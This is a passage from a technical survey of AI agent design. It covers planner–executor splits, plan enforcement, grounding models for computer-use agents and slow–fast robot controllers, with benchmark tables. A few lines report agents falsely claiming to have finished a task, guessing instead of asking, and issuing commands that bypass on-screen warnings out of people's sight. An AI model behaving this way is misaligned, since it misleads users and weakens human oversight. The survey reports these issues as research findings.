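| Symbolic plan | Fixed between steps, open within a step | The hotel is fixed; category and amount are open | A false precondition blocks the step, and the planner must find another | When the "after" conditions hold | Any method that produces the right conditions |

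A more detailed plan requires the planner to have more information. The planner can write the sentence without the invoice's location, but the numbered list works only if the invoice is on the website under that booking number. Robot planners can also give the executor positions in space, or vectors of numbers that people can't read.

### From every detail to a bare subgoal

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, instruct their planner to leave the executor "ZERO judgment calls". They call such a plan "decision-complete". Each step must specify the exact tool and arguments, what to do with the result, and what to do if the call fails. They adopted this rule to stop executors from asking the user for information the executors could look up.

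The executor's own instructions give it back some judgement. If a tool call fails, it should try another tool or argument. If the plan lacks a value, it should derive the value from earlier results or search for it. Some gaps are unavoidable because the planner finishes before the executor has seen any results. The executor is also not allowed to stop and ask. In the expense claim, an executor that cannot find the invoice would have to keep looking for something to attach, even though the employee could have told it that the hotel sends invoices by post.

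The study compared pairings of planner and executor models on five sets of tasks. For each set, the table shows the most accurate pairing (the lowest-cost one if several tied) and the best result from a single model in both roles.

| Tasks | Planner and executor | Accuracy | Cost per task | Best single model in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (varied tools) | GPT-5.4, MiniMax-M2.7 | 80.4% | $0.042 | 72.4%, at about twice the cost |
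| SWE-bench Lite (software bugs) | GPT-5.4, MiniMax-M2.7 | 76.2% | $0.021 | 68.2%, at a higher cost |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | Claude Opus 4.6, Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | $0.108 | 80.2%, for $1.283 |
| MedAgentBench (patient records) | GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 | 93.3% | $0.011 | 93.3%, at about six times the cost |
| FinanceBench (company reports) | Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B | 60.0% | $0.009 | 57.3% |

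Choosing the best of many pairings makes the winner look better than it is, but the rankings were fairly stable. When the researchers chose a pairing using half the tasks, they picked the overall winner on four of the five sets and the runner-up on the other.

Most of the savings come from using a cheap executor. In one FinanceBench run, the planner wrote an average of 634 tokens per task, while the executor read 239,071. The executor read so many because it reread the growing record of tool results at every turn. Across all the two-model teams, the executor typically cost about six times as much as the planner.

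These plans seem to leave the executor some decisions, because accuracy depended heavily on which model executed them. With GPT-5.4 as the planner on MCP-Atlas, accuracy ranged from 35% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the executor to 80% with MiniMax-M2.7. Some of that gap may reflect mistakes in calling tools rather than poor judgement, but it would probably be much smaller if the executor only followed instructions.

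The balance also depended on the task, even with the same plan format. On FinanceBench, replacing a 4-billion-parameter executor with a 27-billion-parameter one raised accuracy by 34 points on average, while the same upgrade to the planner lowered it by 6. On MedAgentBench, the planner upgrade added 29 points and the executor upgrade only 3. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the task, which is mostly a matter of choosing the right query for the patient database, something the planner can do in advance.

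A detailed plan is also easier to check before it runs. On MCP-Atlas, the researchers added a model to check plans for omitted parts of the request, steps the executor could not carry out, and steps that relied on results no earlier step produced. With GPT-5.4 checking plans by GLM-5.1, accuracy rose from 70% to 84%. With the roles reversed, it fell from 80% to 75%, so the checker also has to plan well. The study did not test looser plans, so it does not show whether deciding everything in advance helps.

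At the other extreme, an orchestrator can give a worker a bare subgoal such as "get the hotel invoice" and let it choose every action. The human-written plans in Aghzal and colleagues' test of web agents were close to this. The worker can then switch from the email to the website without a new plan, but it can also attach a booking confirmation instead of an invoice and report that it has finished.

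### Checking steps and repairing plans

Some systems keep the plan in ordinary English but use conventional software to control how the executor works through it. In Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, the plan can include a few keywords, such as IF, GOTO and FORALL. The system compiles it into numbered steps and then carries them out as follows:

1. Before starting, a model lists the constraints that a correct answer must satisfy, with one requirement per item.
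2. For each step, the system chooses between an existing tool, newly written Python code and a direct answer from a model. The plan's author can also specify which to use.
3. The system checks the format and meaning of the output, then any constraints that apply to that step.
4. If a check fails, it tries again with a record of the error.
5. After a set number of failures, it accepts a model's answer without further checks and moves on.

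The researchers observed that a model told to do something for every item in a list often does it for only some of them, so the system turns "FORALL card payments, enter the expense" into a separate sub-step for each payment. With IF, the plan's author fixes the branches, but the executor still needs a model to judge whether the condition holds and therefore which branch applies.

The fallback weakens the guarantee where it matters most, because steps that repeatedly fail the checks eventually go through unchecked. That may be acceptable for a mathematics problem, but the designer of an expenses agent would probably prefer the agent to stop.

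RunAgent used GPT-4o throughout. The table compares its accuracy with that of GPT-4o alone and that of GPT-4o given the same kind of plan in its instructions.

| Tasks | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a plan | RunAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 58.3% | 46.9% | 81.1% |
| Trip planning | 3.1% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| Statistics | 72.2% | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Calculus | 70.7% | 65.9% | 78.1% |
| Differential equations | 50.0% | 42.0% | 62.0% |

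On four of the five sets, GPT-4o did worse when given a plan and better when the plan was enforced. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that a plan distracts the model from solving the problem without ensuring that it works step by step. RunAgent still scored 75.4% on calendar scheduling with constraint checking switched off, so the constraints were not the main reason for the improvement. Code, tools and repeated attempts may explain much of the rest, and GPT-4o is an old model and may follow plans less well than current ones.

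*Plan-and-Patch* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a more rigid format. The plan is a tree of subgoals, and each step at the bottom of the tree contains an action, its arguments and the expected observation. In a crafting game, for example, one step is to fetch one pink tulip, with the expected observation "Got 1 pink tulip". The executor must carry out the steps in order.

If the run fails, the executor reads the plan and the record of the run, selects the part that needs to change and explains why. The planner then rewrites only that part. This suits a diffusion language model, which can fill a gap using the text on both sides, but the researchers also trained an ordinary left-to-right model to do it.

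Before any repairs, the two planners completed 44% and 46% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 38% for ReAct. In the crafting game they completed 63% and 66%, compared with 48%. Repairing failed plans was harder. On the 175 failures where the researchers could compare the two methods, the repair rate was 12 points lower for the diffusion planner and 9 points lower for the other when the executor chose the faulty part than when a judge with access to a correct plan chose it. An error may appear several steps after the step that caused it. For instance, if the planner chose the wrong payment, the first visible error might be an invoice that does not match.

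The paper's combined success rates, about 60% on ALFWorld and 69% to 72% in the crafting game, need careful interpretation. According to the table, they include repairs in which the executor chose the faulty part, but they match the totals calculated from the repair rates with the judge's help. Each repaired plan also restarted from the beginning, which is impossible once an agent has submitted a claim.

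In the same study, the plan's format affected results even when its actions stayed the same. When Kumar and colleagues retrained both planners to write prose with headings and numbered steps, first-attempt success rose by 18 to 22 points on ALFWorld and 6 to 12 in the crafting game. But the diffusion planner repaired fewer failures, 21% instead of 28% on ALFWorld and 5% instead of 16% in the crafting game. The failures differed between formats, so these repair rates are only roughly comparable. Prose may be easier for a language model to carry out, but explicit boundaries between the parts of a plan make it easier to replace one part and keep the rest.

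### Do agents follow their own plans?

Oota and colleagues, whose success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash appeared in the previous section, also measured whether agents did what they had planned. They tested three models on four benchmarks under three conditions:

- The model works in an ordinary ReAct loop with no separate plan.
- The model chooses one of four planning patterns and writes a plan, which the same ReAct loop receives as text.
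- The model chooses a pattern, and a conventional program sends the task to an executor built for that pattern.

The four patterns leave different amounts to decide during execution. A predefined plan is a complete list that never changes, while a sequential plan can change after each step. A hierarchical plan assigns subgoals to workers. In search, the system writes several competing plans, carries out each one from a fresh start, and uses a model to pick the best result.

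To measure whether the ReAct loop preserved the plan, the researchers wrote matching rules for each benchmark. Their software removed text that did not describe an action, then matched each remaining step to an action of the right kind on the right object. A run counted as preserving the plan only if every step had a match in the planned order. The agent could take extra actions between steps, so one that looked on two countertops before finding a mug could still pass. An action could count as a match whether or not it worked.

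| Runs that preserved the plan | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena (websites) | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks. Eight of the nine results fit, but Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench does not. With WebArena, the range is 12% to 68%. Plan length does not explain why agents followed their plans more often on WebArena. Oota and colleagues treat it as a special case with short plans, averaging 3.3 to 3.8 steps, but their table gives averages of 5.1 to 6.7 steps, about the same as on the other benchmarks.

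Within each benchmark, agents generally preserved longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, the rate was 37% to 50% for plans of four or five steps, 5% to 21% for six or seven, and close to zero for longer plans. Some decline is inevitable because one missing step fails the whole run. An agent with a 90% chance of carrying out each step in order would preserve 59% of five-step plans and 35% of ten-step plans, a smaller drop than the one on ALFWorld.

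The measurements are also imprecise. Two people who could see both the plan and the actions judged whether the agent followed the plan in 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and they agreed on only 71. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the software's agreement with each of them was similar, at 0.31 and 0.34.

The executors built for each pattern did not need this test, because a program holds the plan and gives the model one step at a time, in order. This does not determine what the model does within a step or guarantee that it completes the plan. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans had an average of 13.7 parts, of which the agent completed 2.0 within its action limit. It finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. Hierarchical planning was still DeepSeek's most successful pattern on the benchmark, so the agent did not need to complete the plan to fix the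 bug.

### How much does enforcement help?

Oota and colleagues compare pattern-specific executors with a ReAct loop that received a plan as text. With DeepSeek and the best single pattern imposed on every task, the pattern-specific executors raised success from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, using search, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on SWE-bench, using the hierarchical pattern. When the executor instead matched the pattern the model had chosen, success was 0.72 on ALFWorld and 0.42 on SWE-bench. The models' choices did no better than the same choices shuffled at random between tasks.

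Search also makes several attempts at each task, an average of 3.35 across the study. To allow for this, the researchers ran plain ReAct three times and had the same kind of judge pick a result. This raised DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld to 0.53, far below search's 0.92, so extra attempts explain little of that gain. On SWE-bench it raised the rate to 0.41, most of the way to search's 0.44.

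The closest test of enforcement alone is to compare the predefined pattern with the ReAct loop that receives a plan, since both use one plan and one attempt. On ALFWorld, enforcing a fixed list raised success from 0.15 to 0.52 for Gemma, the weakest model there, and from 0.48 to 0.56 for DeepSeek. Qwen barely changed, from 0.54 to 0.55. On WebArena, enforcement lowered DeepSeek's success from 0.47 to 0.37. The comparison is imperfect because the ReAct loop's plans came from a mixture of patterns, but it suggests that a fixed list mainly helps models that would otherwise lose track of the task.

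### Ignoring a good plan or obeying a bad one

An executor that always obeys will also carry out the planner's mistakes. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) uses such an executor deliberately, to simulate students learning to program. Language models simulate novices poorly because they tend to correct their own deliberate errors. *BEAGLE* therefore separates a strategist, which writes a goal, a state of mind and an instruction, from an executor, which turns the instruction into code. The executor can see the existing code but is meant to follow the instruction rather than diagnose the problem.

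With this split, the simulated students repeated the same type of error in 86% of cases, compared with 65% when one model did both jobs. Wang and colleagues also hide some error messages and block certain knowledge, so the split is not the only cause of the repeated errors. Still, the difference shows how much an executor may correct unasked when nothing prevents it. Such correction is a fault in a simulated student but would be useful in most other agents.

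In an ordinary agent, following bad plans can hurt performance, as happened with the untrained planner in Plan-and-Act. Such plans can be hard to detect in advance. In Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, a model rated each plan's quality without seeing the result, and the correlation between its ratings and success was never stronger than 0.18. A supervisor who approves plans because they look sensible may have the same problem.

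The right amount of discretion depends on which component has the relevant information. If the planner has read the company's rules and left the minibar charge out of the claim, the executor should not add it just because it appears on the invoice. But if the plan gives the amount as 212.00 and the invoice shows 221.00, the executor has the better evidence. Entering the planned amount would follow the plan but make the claim wrong, and silently changing it would hide a discrepancy that might matter. The safest response is to stop and report the discrepancy, which requires a plan that allows stopping and a planner or person who can respond.

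### Where the decisions are made

A plan's format shows which decisions the planner has written down, but not whether the executor has to follow them. A program that runs a numbered list line by line must follow it, while a ReAct loop that reads the same list can depart from it. Even a binding list can leave the executor important decisions within a step. An auditor therefore needs to know how the executor uses the plan, as well as what the plan says, to find out where a decision is made.

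A tester can check whether the plan controls a choice by changing only that detail in the plan and running the agent on a test copy of the website. If the plan's category changes from "Lodging" to "Meals" and the executor still enters "Lodging", the executor is choosing the category. If it enters "Meals", the plan controls the category, and approving the plan gives a supervisor control over it.

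## Do computer-use agents need a separate model for locating and clicking?

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Before every click, they have to find the target on the screen, because a plan step such as "click Add expense" doesn't specify where the button is. In a modular agent, a general model describes the action and a separate grounding model finds the location. In an end-to-end agent, one model does both. The strongest models of 2026 can locate their own clicks, so a separate grounding model is no longer necessary, although a strong planner paired with a small grounding model can do nearly as well.

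### How a grounding model learns to find a button

Early agents rarely had to find a button in an image, because conventional software gave the model a numbered list of the buttons and fields on the screen, and the model picked a number. Grounding models, which came later, take a screenshot and a description of the action and return coordinates, such as 1,612 pixels from the left edge and 208 from the top. Early examples include SeeClick, UGround and OS-Atlas, all from 2024. Tang, Lu and colleagues credit SeeClick and UGround, among others, with showing that accuracy improves with more data and larger models (*ClawGUI*, 2026).

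Training examples are easy to produce because a computer can label them. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) loaded web pages in an automated browser, took screenshots and read the position of every button from the page's code. For text, tables and drawings, they generated the images themselves, so they knew where each character, cell or shape was. They produced 50 million examples, each with a screenshot, an instruction and the correct coordinates, and used them to train Phi-Ground-Any, a 4-billion-parameter model.

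In most tests, a click is correct if it falls inside the target's box. ScreenSpot-Pro, one of the best known, applies this rule to professional software on high-resolution screens. Zhang and colleagues object that it covers only single clicks and depends too much on knowing particular programs. Even a person can't click Photoshop's "dodge tool" without knowing what its icon looks like. Their test, CUActSpot, has 206 tasks that include dragging and drawing.

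The table compares scores on the two tests. The last column shows success on OSWorld, a set of complete desktop tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the planner and at most 30 actions per run.

| Grounding model | ScreenSpot-Pro | CUActSpot | OSWorld with GPT-5.4 as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGround-V1-7B (2024) | 31.1% | 6.7% | Not tested |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B (2024) | 18.9% | 7.8% | Not tested |
| MAI-UI-8B (2025) | 65.8% | 15.3% | 38.2% |
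| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (2026) | 71.1% | 15.4% | 37.7% |
| Phi-Ground-Any-4B (2026) | 26.3% | 44.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 44.5% | 63.6% | 44.1% |

ScreenSpot-Pro scores were a poor guide to usefulness here. GUI-Owl scored highest on that benchmark but lowest on OSWorld. After extra training on clicks in common programs, Phi-Ground-Any's ScreenSpot-Pro score rose to 41.5%, but its CUActSpot score fell to 36.5%.

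Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have kept rising. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (MAI-UI Team, 2026) gives 76.6% for a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, or 81.5% when the model can zoom in. Tang and colleagues found that prompt wording and image resolution can each shift a result by several points, so small differences between published scores mean little.

### One click in two designs

Suppose the agent has opened the expenses website and needs a blank entry for the hotel. In a modular agent, the click takes four steps:

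1. The planner reads the task, the history and a screenshot, and writes "Click the Add expense button at the top right".
2. The grounding model reads that sentence and the same screenshot, and returns the point (1612, 208).
3. An ordinary program moves the pointer there, then presses and releases the mouse button.
4. The website opens the entry, and the planner receives a new screenshot.

In an end-to-end agent, one model reads the task, history and screenshot, and writes the action with its coordinates, often after a sentence of reasoning. The mouse event and the new screenshot follow in the same way.

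Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues (2026), in *EchoPath*, write planning and grounding as two functions. In simplified notation,

*p* = *F*(*g*, *h*, *o*) and *a* = *G*(*p*, *o*),

where *o* is the screenshot, *p* the described step and *a* the action, and *g* and *h* again stand for the goal and the history. An end-to-end agent has a single policy that goes from *g*, *h* and *o* to *a*. In a modular agent, *G* receives neither the goal nor the history, so *p* has to include whatever matters from them.

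This causes trouble if the page lists two hotel payments, each with its own "Attach receipt" link. The instruction "Click Attach receipt for the hotel" fits both. The planner may have identified which payment the invoice belongs to, but the instruction doesn't include that information, so the grounding model may click the wrong link. Other actions, such as tracing the outline of an object in a photograph, are hard to describe in words.

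### What each design gains

Outsiders often can't retrain the strongest general model available, but a modular agent lets a designer use it and improve only the part that finds things on the screen. In Zhang and colleagues' OSWorld runs, the 4-billion-parameter grounding model came within two points of GPT-5.4 doing its own grounding. With only a few hundred tasks, that gap could be due to chance.

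Agents may not need a grounding model for most clicks in repeated tasks. EchoPath stores a picture of each button the agent clicks and searches for it in the new screenshot, so it can find the button again after the window moves or the resolution changes. In tests on repeated tasks, this reduced median token use by more than 90% and median running time by about 60%. If the picture search fails but the step still makes sense, EchoPath uses a model to find the button. If the wrong program is open, it returns to planning.

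An end-to-end agent has access to the goal and the history when it chooses a location, and training can improve planning and grounding together. However, its training data is harder to produce. A grounding example needs one labelled screenshot, whereas an example of a whole task needs working software, a sequence of actions and a way to check the result. The Qwen-UI-Agent team ran about 10,000 simulated environments at once to train its model by reinforcement learning.

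An end-to-end agent can also be the executor in a larger system. For tasks that span a phone and a computer, the same team put a planner above Qwen-UI-Agent. The planner assigns whole subtasks, such as finding the receipts in the phone's photo gallery, and Qwen-UI-Agent chooses the individual taps and clicks.

None of these results isolates the effect of separating the two jobs. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4 had to describe each action in a sentence even when it did its own grounding, so their best result did not come from a true end-to-end agent.

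### Scores on short and long tasks

OSWorld's original 369 tasks take a person a median of about two minutes. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, people completed 72.36% of them and the best model completed 12.24% (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026, *Desktop-Delta Bench*). By July 2026, leading agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. In August, an agent from a company in Zhejiang topped the OSWorld leaderboard with 90.2%, according to a Hangzhou news site (赵, 2026, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*). The human figure comes from the original version, so comparing it with the recent agent scores is approximate.

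Longer tasks are much harder. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) introduced 108 tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours. Its binary score counts only finished tasks, while its partial score gives credit for parts of a task. The table uses figures from the Qwen-UI-Agent report.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0, binary | OSWorld 2.0, partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 20.6% | 54.8% |
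| Qwen-UI-Agent | 79.5% | 13.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 4.6% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 4.6% | 22.1% |

These agents choose their own coordinates, but the table doesn't show whether that design is better. Zhang and colleagues stopped their modular agents after 30 actions, while the OSWorld 2.0 runs allowed 500 steps and the OSWorld-Verified column has no stated limit. Qwen-UI-Agent can also type commands, which the modular agents in that comparison could not do.

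Newer OSWorld 2.0 figures are higher but hard to interpret. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported 73% in August for Simular's agent Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cross treats the 73% as the share of tasks completed. If it is a partial score, it should be compared with Claude's partial score of 54.8%, not its completion rate of 20.6%.

### Are the failures on long tasks bad clicks?

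One of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks is an expense claim. The agent has to follow a written guide, fill in an old-fashioned web form, match receipts to bank charges and find the employee's details in an earlier report. During the task, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The records also have an inconsistency that only the user can resolve.

If such a task took 300 actions, each with a 99% chance of success, and no mistake could be undone, the agent would finish only about 5% of the time. But the agent can usually see a missed click in the next screenshot and try again, while a wrong amount in the form is harder to notice because it looks like a right one.

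*OSWorld 2.0* found that agents carried out individual actions well. It attributes most failures to agents forgetting constraints, missing information that arrived partway through, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping final checks. The high partial scores fit this explanation, since an agent that could not operate the software would rarely get halfway through a task. Perception still caused some failures. On the 45 of 108 tasks that required visual or spatial precision, GPT-5.5 had an average partial score of 51.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 had 43.9%.

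Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *OSWorld-Pro*. They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals and used a language model to judge whether each step made progress. The table shows the results for two kinds of action.

| Model | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer movements that made progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 44.9% |
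| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% |

MiniMax M3 often missed its target, for example when trying to close a window, while the Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely missed theirs. The percentages reflect more than grounding, because a precise click on the wrong button also makes no progress. The judge was also less reliable than human reviewers at judging progress.

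OSWorld-Pro also contains many higher-level failures. Claude Opus 5 once took 59 steps unrelated to its subgoal. On impossible subgoals, Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 39.8 steps, compared with 9.5 for Opus 5.

The main evidence that grounding is still a problem for strong models comes from Zhang and colleagues' study of GPT-5.4 on nearly 200 tasks. In office work, grounding was the most important source of error, and complex actions such as dragging failed far more often than simple clicks. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because strong models now hit ordinary buttons reliably but are less dependable when they drag or draw, and better aim would not fix most of their failures on long tasks. Execution is still a serious limit for weaker models, such as MiniMax M3 and the small models in Aghzal and colleagues' test of web agents.

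### Commands in place of clicks

Many computer-use agents now type commands as well as click. Suppose the employee needs to rename forty receipt images to include the date and the seller. Renaming them through the screen takes several actions per file, but one short script can rename them all. The script identifies files by name, so the agent doesn't have to find anything on the screen, and it gets the result back as text.

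Commands made up 41% of Qwen-UI-Agent's actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55% on OSWorld 2.0. In one task, it had to choose among many photographs. It used a script to combine them into a single labelled image, then looked at that instead of opening each one.

An agent may have to learn when to click and when to use code. In *OS-Helix*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave a code tool to a model that had been working only by clicking, and its success rate on OSWorld-Verified fell from about 34% to about 32%. They then trained a different model on examples that mixed clicking and code, followed by reinforcement learning, and it reached 66.44%. In early reinforcement learning experiments, the agent used more and more code while its performance got worse. Code actions are much longer than clicks, so they had too much influence on training until the researchers gave every step equal weight.

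Mixed control can also save steps. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to use commands for batch work and precise edits, and the screen for anything that depends on layout. On OSWorld, it completed 16.8 percentage points more tasks than with clicking alone, in 57% fewer steps. Part of that gain may come from the extra training. *LongHorizon-Harness* is more modular, with a separate role for commands that works on the same virtual computer as the clicking and typing tools.

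In *CLI-Anything*, Yang, Fan and Huang (2026) argue that agents should use commands by default, and they build command-line controls for existing programs. They accept that an agent still needs the screen when a program hides its internal state, offers nothing that commands can control, or shows its results only as an image. Tang and colleagues add that people can't easily watch or interrupt an agent that works through commands.

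That drawback matters because a command can contain many decisions. On the expenses website, choosing a category and typing an amount are separate actions, and the agent can look at the page after each one. A single command could enter every category and amount in the claim before anyone sees the result. It could also bypass a warning that appears only on the page. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, and it did worse when a task's constraints appeared only on the screen.

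### Is clicking like steering?

A grounding model, which locates the button to click, does not meet the definition of a level of control because it has no feedback loop of its own. It chooses a point once, and nothing corrects the pointer on its way there. The next screenshot goes to the planner, which decides whether to try again, so the grounding model works more like a lookup service for the planner. Operational control in driving also involves small movements over short periods, but a driver corrects the steering many times in a few seconds.

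The screen also usually stays the same while the model thinks, as when it is filling in a form. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, the software paused for three seconds after every action. Agents can even act several times between screenshots, whereas a driver could not safely make several steering corrections between glances at the road. In its best runs, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged nearly five tool calls per step.

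Waiting does not solve every timing problem. Pillai and colleagues point out that a slow program may not have updated the screen by the agent's next screenshot, so the agent may mistake the old screen for the result of its action. Some controls also need repeated correction. The Qwen-UI-Agent team studied another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on real phones and found that 9.1% of its failures involved controls such as sliders and date wheels. The model kept swiping by a fixed amount and overshot in both directions, instead of checking the value and making smaller movements.

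The closest match to operational control in these studies was a program that an agent wrote for itself. Qwen-UI-Agent had to score at least 100 in a browser game in which a running dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The obstacles kept moving while the model processed each screenshot, so it could not choose every jump itself. Instead, it wrote a small controller that read the screen and pressed the keys, then revised the code after each failure. When the game switched to night mode and the colours inverted, the model changed how the controller detected obstacles. The final version made 50 jumps in 60 seconds and scored 156. The controller ran in a fast feedback loop and the model revised it in a slower one, so the agent had two levels of control without a separate grounding model.

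## Do slow and fast systems in robots amount to levels of control?

A robot has the same problem as the agent in the dinosaur game, because the world keeps moving while the model works out what to do. Many robots therefore combine a large, slow model with a small, fast one. These amount to two levels of control only if the slow model makes decisions of its own and the fast model acts on them. Some designs clearly work this way, but in one experiment a robot did just as well after researchers erased the target positions from its plan.

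### Why a robot cannot wait for a large model

Most of these systems use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Developers usually build a VLA from a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the web. *UniFS* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that these large models limit many VLAs to 1 to 10 updates per second, whereas stable control in a changing environment takes more than 50. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at 20 to 50. It adds that the meaning of a scene, such as which objects are on the table, changes only about once a second, so a robot that reinterprets everything before each movement wastes most of that work.

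The largest general models are far slower. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra guided a simulated walking robot and took an average of 40 seconds per call. A 30-second walk needed 250 calls, or almost three hours of computing. The simulator paused while the model worked, but a real robot would have fallen over. For comparison, people begin to correct their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object starts to slip.

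### What the slow part passes to the fast part

Figure's *Helix*, a 2025 model for humanoid robots, is one of the best-known designs. Its slow part, which Figure calls System 2, is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. Between 7 and 9 times a second, it condenses the instruction, a camera image and the positions of the wrists and fingers into a latent vector, a list of numbers that people can't interpret. The fast part, System 1, has 80 million parameters. It combines the latest vector with newer images to set targets for the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second.

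System 1 never waits for System 2, so it uses each vector for about 25 updates. Figure trained the two parts together and built a delay into the training data to match the one on the real robot.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a 2026 successor that controls the whole body. Figure reports that the new system unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute task that combined walking, balancing and handling dishes. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* reports that System 1 still runs at 200 updates per second but now directs a third part, System 0. This whole-body controller runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact forces. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement.

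Other designs pass down a subtask in words, such as "pick up the cup". Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot uses one model to choose the subtask and another to carry it out, while the company's π0.5 uses a single model to write the subtask and then produce the actions. The table compares seven designs, with update rates where the sources give them.

| Design | Slower part | What it passes on | Faster part |
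|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | Vision-language model, 7–9 updates per second | Latent vector | Small action model, 200 per second |
| Helix 02 | Model that interprets commands and puts behaviours in order | Goals for movement | Action model, 200 per second, then a whole-body controller, 1,000 per second |
| GR00T N1 (NVIDIA) | Vision-language model | Latent representation | Action model |
| Hi Robot | Vision-language model, about one decision per second | Subtask in words | VLA |
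| π0.5 | First stage of one model | Subtask in words | Second stage of the same model, 50 actions per second |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (Google DeepMind) | Fine-tuned Gemini model | Subtask in words | VLA |
| Leap-VLA | Vision-language half of one model, refreshed every 0.5 to 2 seconds in the main tests | Its interpretation of the scene and instruction, with its age | Action half, which plans up to 20 times per second |

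In *ABot-N1* (2026), a navigation system, the slow part marks points on the camera image and explains the choice in text, and the fast part steers towards those points. What the slow part passes on is thus between a sentence and a vector. If the robot goes the wrong way, a developer can check whether the reasoning or the chosen point was at fault.

### Acting on old information

The scene may have changed by the time the fast part uses the slow part's output. Yang and colleagues measured this with Leap-VLA on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On one group of tasks, the robot succeeded 97.5% of the time when the slow part updated every 0.2 seconds. When they slowed the updates to every 2 seconds without retraining, success fell to 61.4%.

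Most of the loss came from a mismatch with training, where the model had always received current information. Training on outdated information raised success to 91.8%. Giving the fast half the age of the information and blanking out part of the older images during training raised it further, to 95.5%. The fast half also receives its own stream of fresh images, so it can detect that a cup has moved even when the slow half's interpretation still places the cup in its old position.

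In UniFS, Sun and colleagues remove the boundary between slow and fast modules. The early layers of the vision-language model update at every step, and the deeper layers update less often. This cut the average time per action from 36.5 to 17.8 milliseconds, and the robot still completed 98.3% of the LIBERO tasks. The slow layers hold information that changes slowly. They do not choose subtasks for the fast layers, so updating them less often saves computation but does not make them a planner.

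### What the names borrow from psychology

The terms "System 1" and "System 2" come from dual-process theory, which Daniel Kahneman popularised in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In his account, System 1 is quick and automatic, as in recognising an angry face, and System 2 is slow and effortful, as in multiplying 17 by 24. Robot designers borrow the contrast in speed and the idea of using effortful thinking sparingly.

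The fast and slow systems in robots divide work differently from Kahneman's System 1 and System 2. When Figure asked a robot running Helix to "pick up the desert item", it chose a toy cactus. Helix's System 2 handles this kind of language understanding, but a person would make the connection immediately and without effort, which is typical of Kahneman's System 1. Helix's System 2 also runs continuously, whereas people tend to think hard only when a quick answer isn't enough.

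The planner that Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, built for household robots is closer to the original idea. It proposes a subtask and normally uses it straight away. If it is unsure, it takes more time:

1. It proposes several alternatives.
2. A second model generates an image of how the scene would look after each one.
3. A third model scores the images, and the planner repeats the process from the most promising ones to look further ahead.
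4. A final model reviews the surviving sequences and writes the next subtask.

Cai and colleagues consider this extra effort worthwhile because precise movement can't make up for a bad choice.

Dual-process theory also describes two kinds of thinking in one mind. It gives no reason to expect two separate modules, or to expect one to control the other. It has no counterpart to System 0 either.

### Systems 2, 1 and 0 as roles

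In November 2026, Grid Robotics proposed defining each system by what it does. System 2 interprets what the user wants, decides how to proceed, calls on skills and tools, and checks the results. System 1 provides those skills, such as grasping, recognising objects and planning a path. System 0 is the interface to the body and keeps the robot balanced and within its physical limits.

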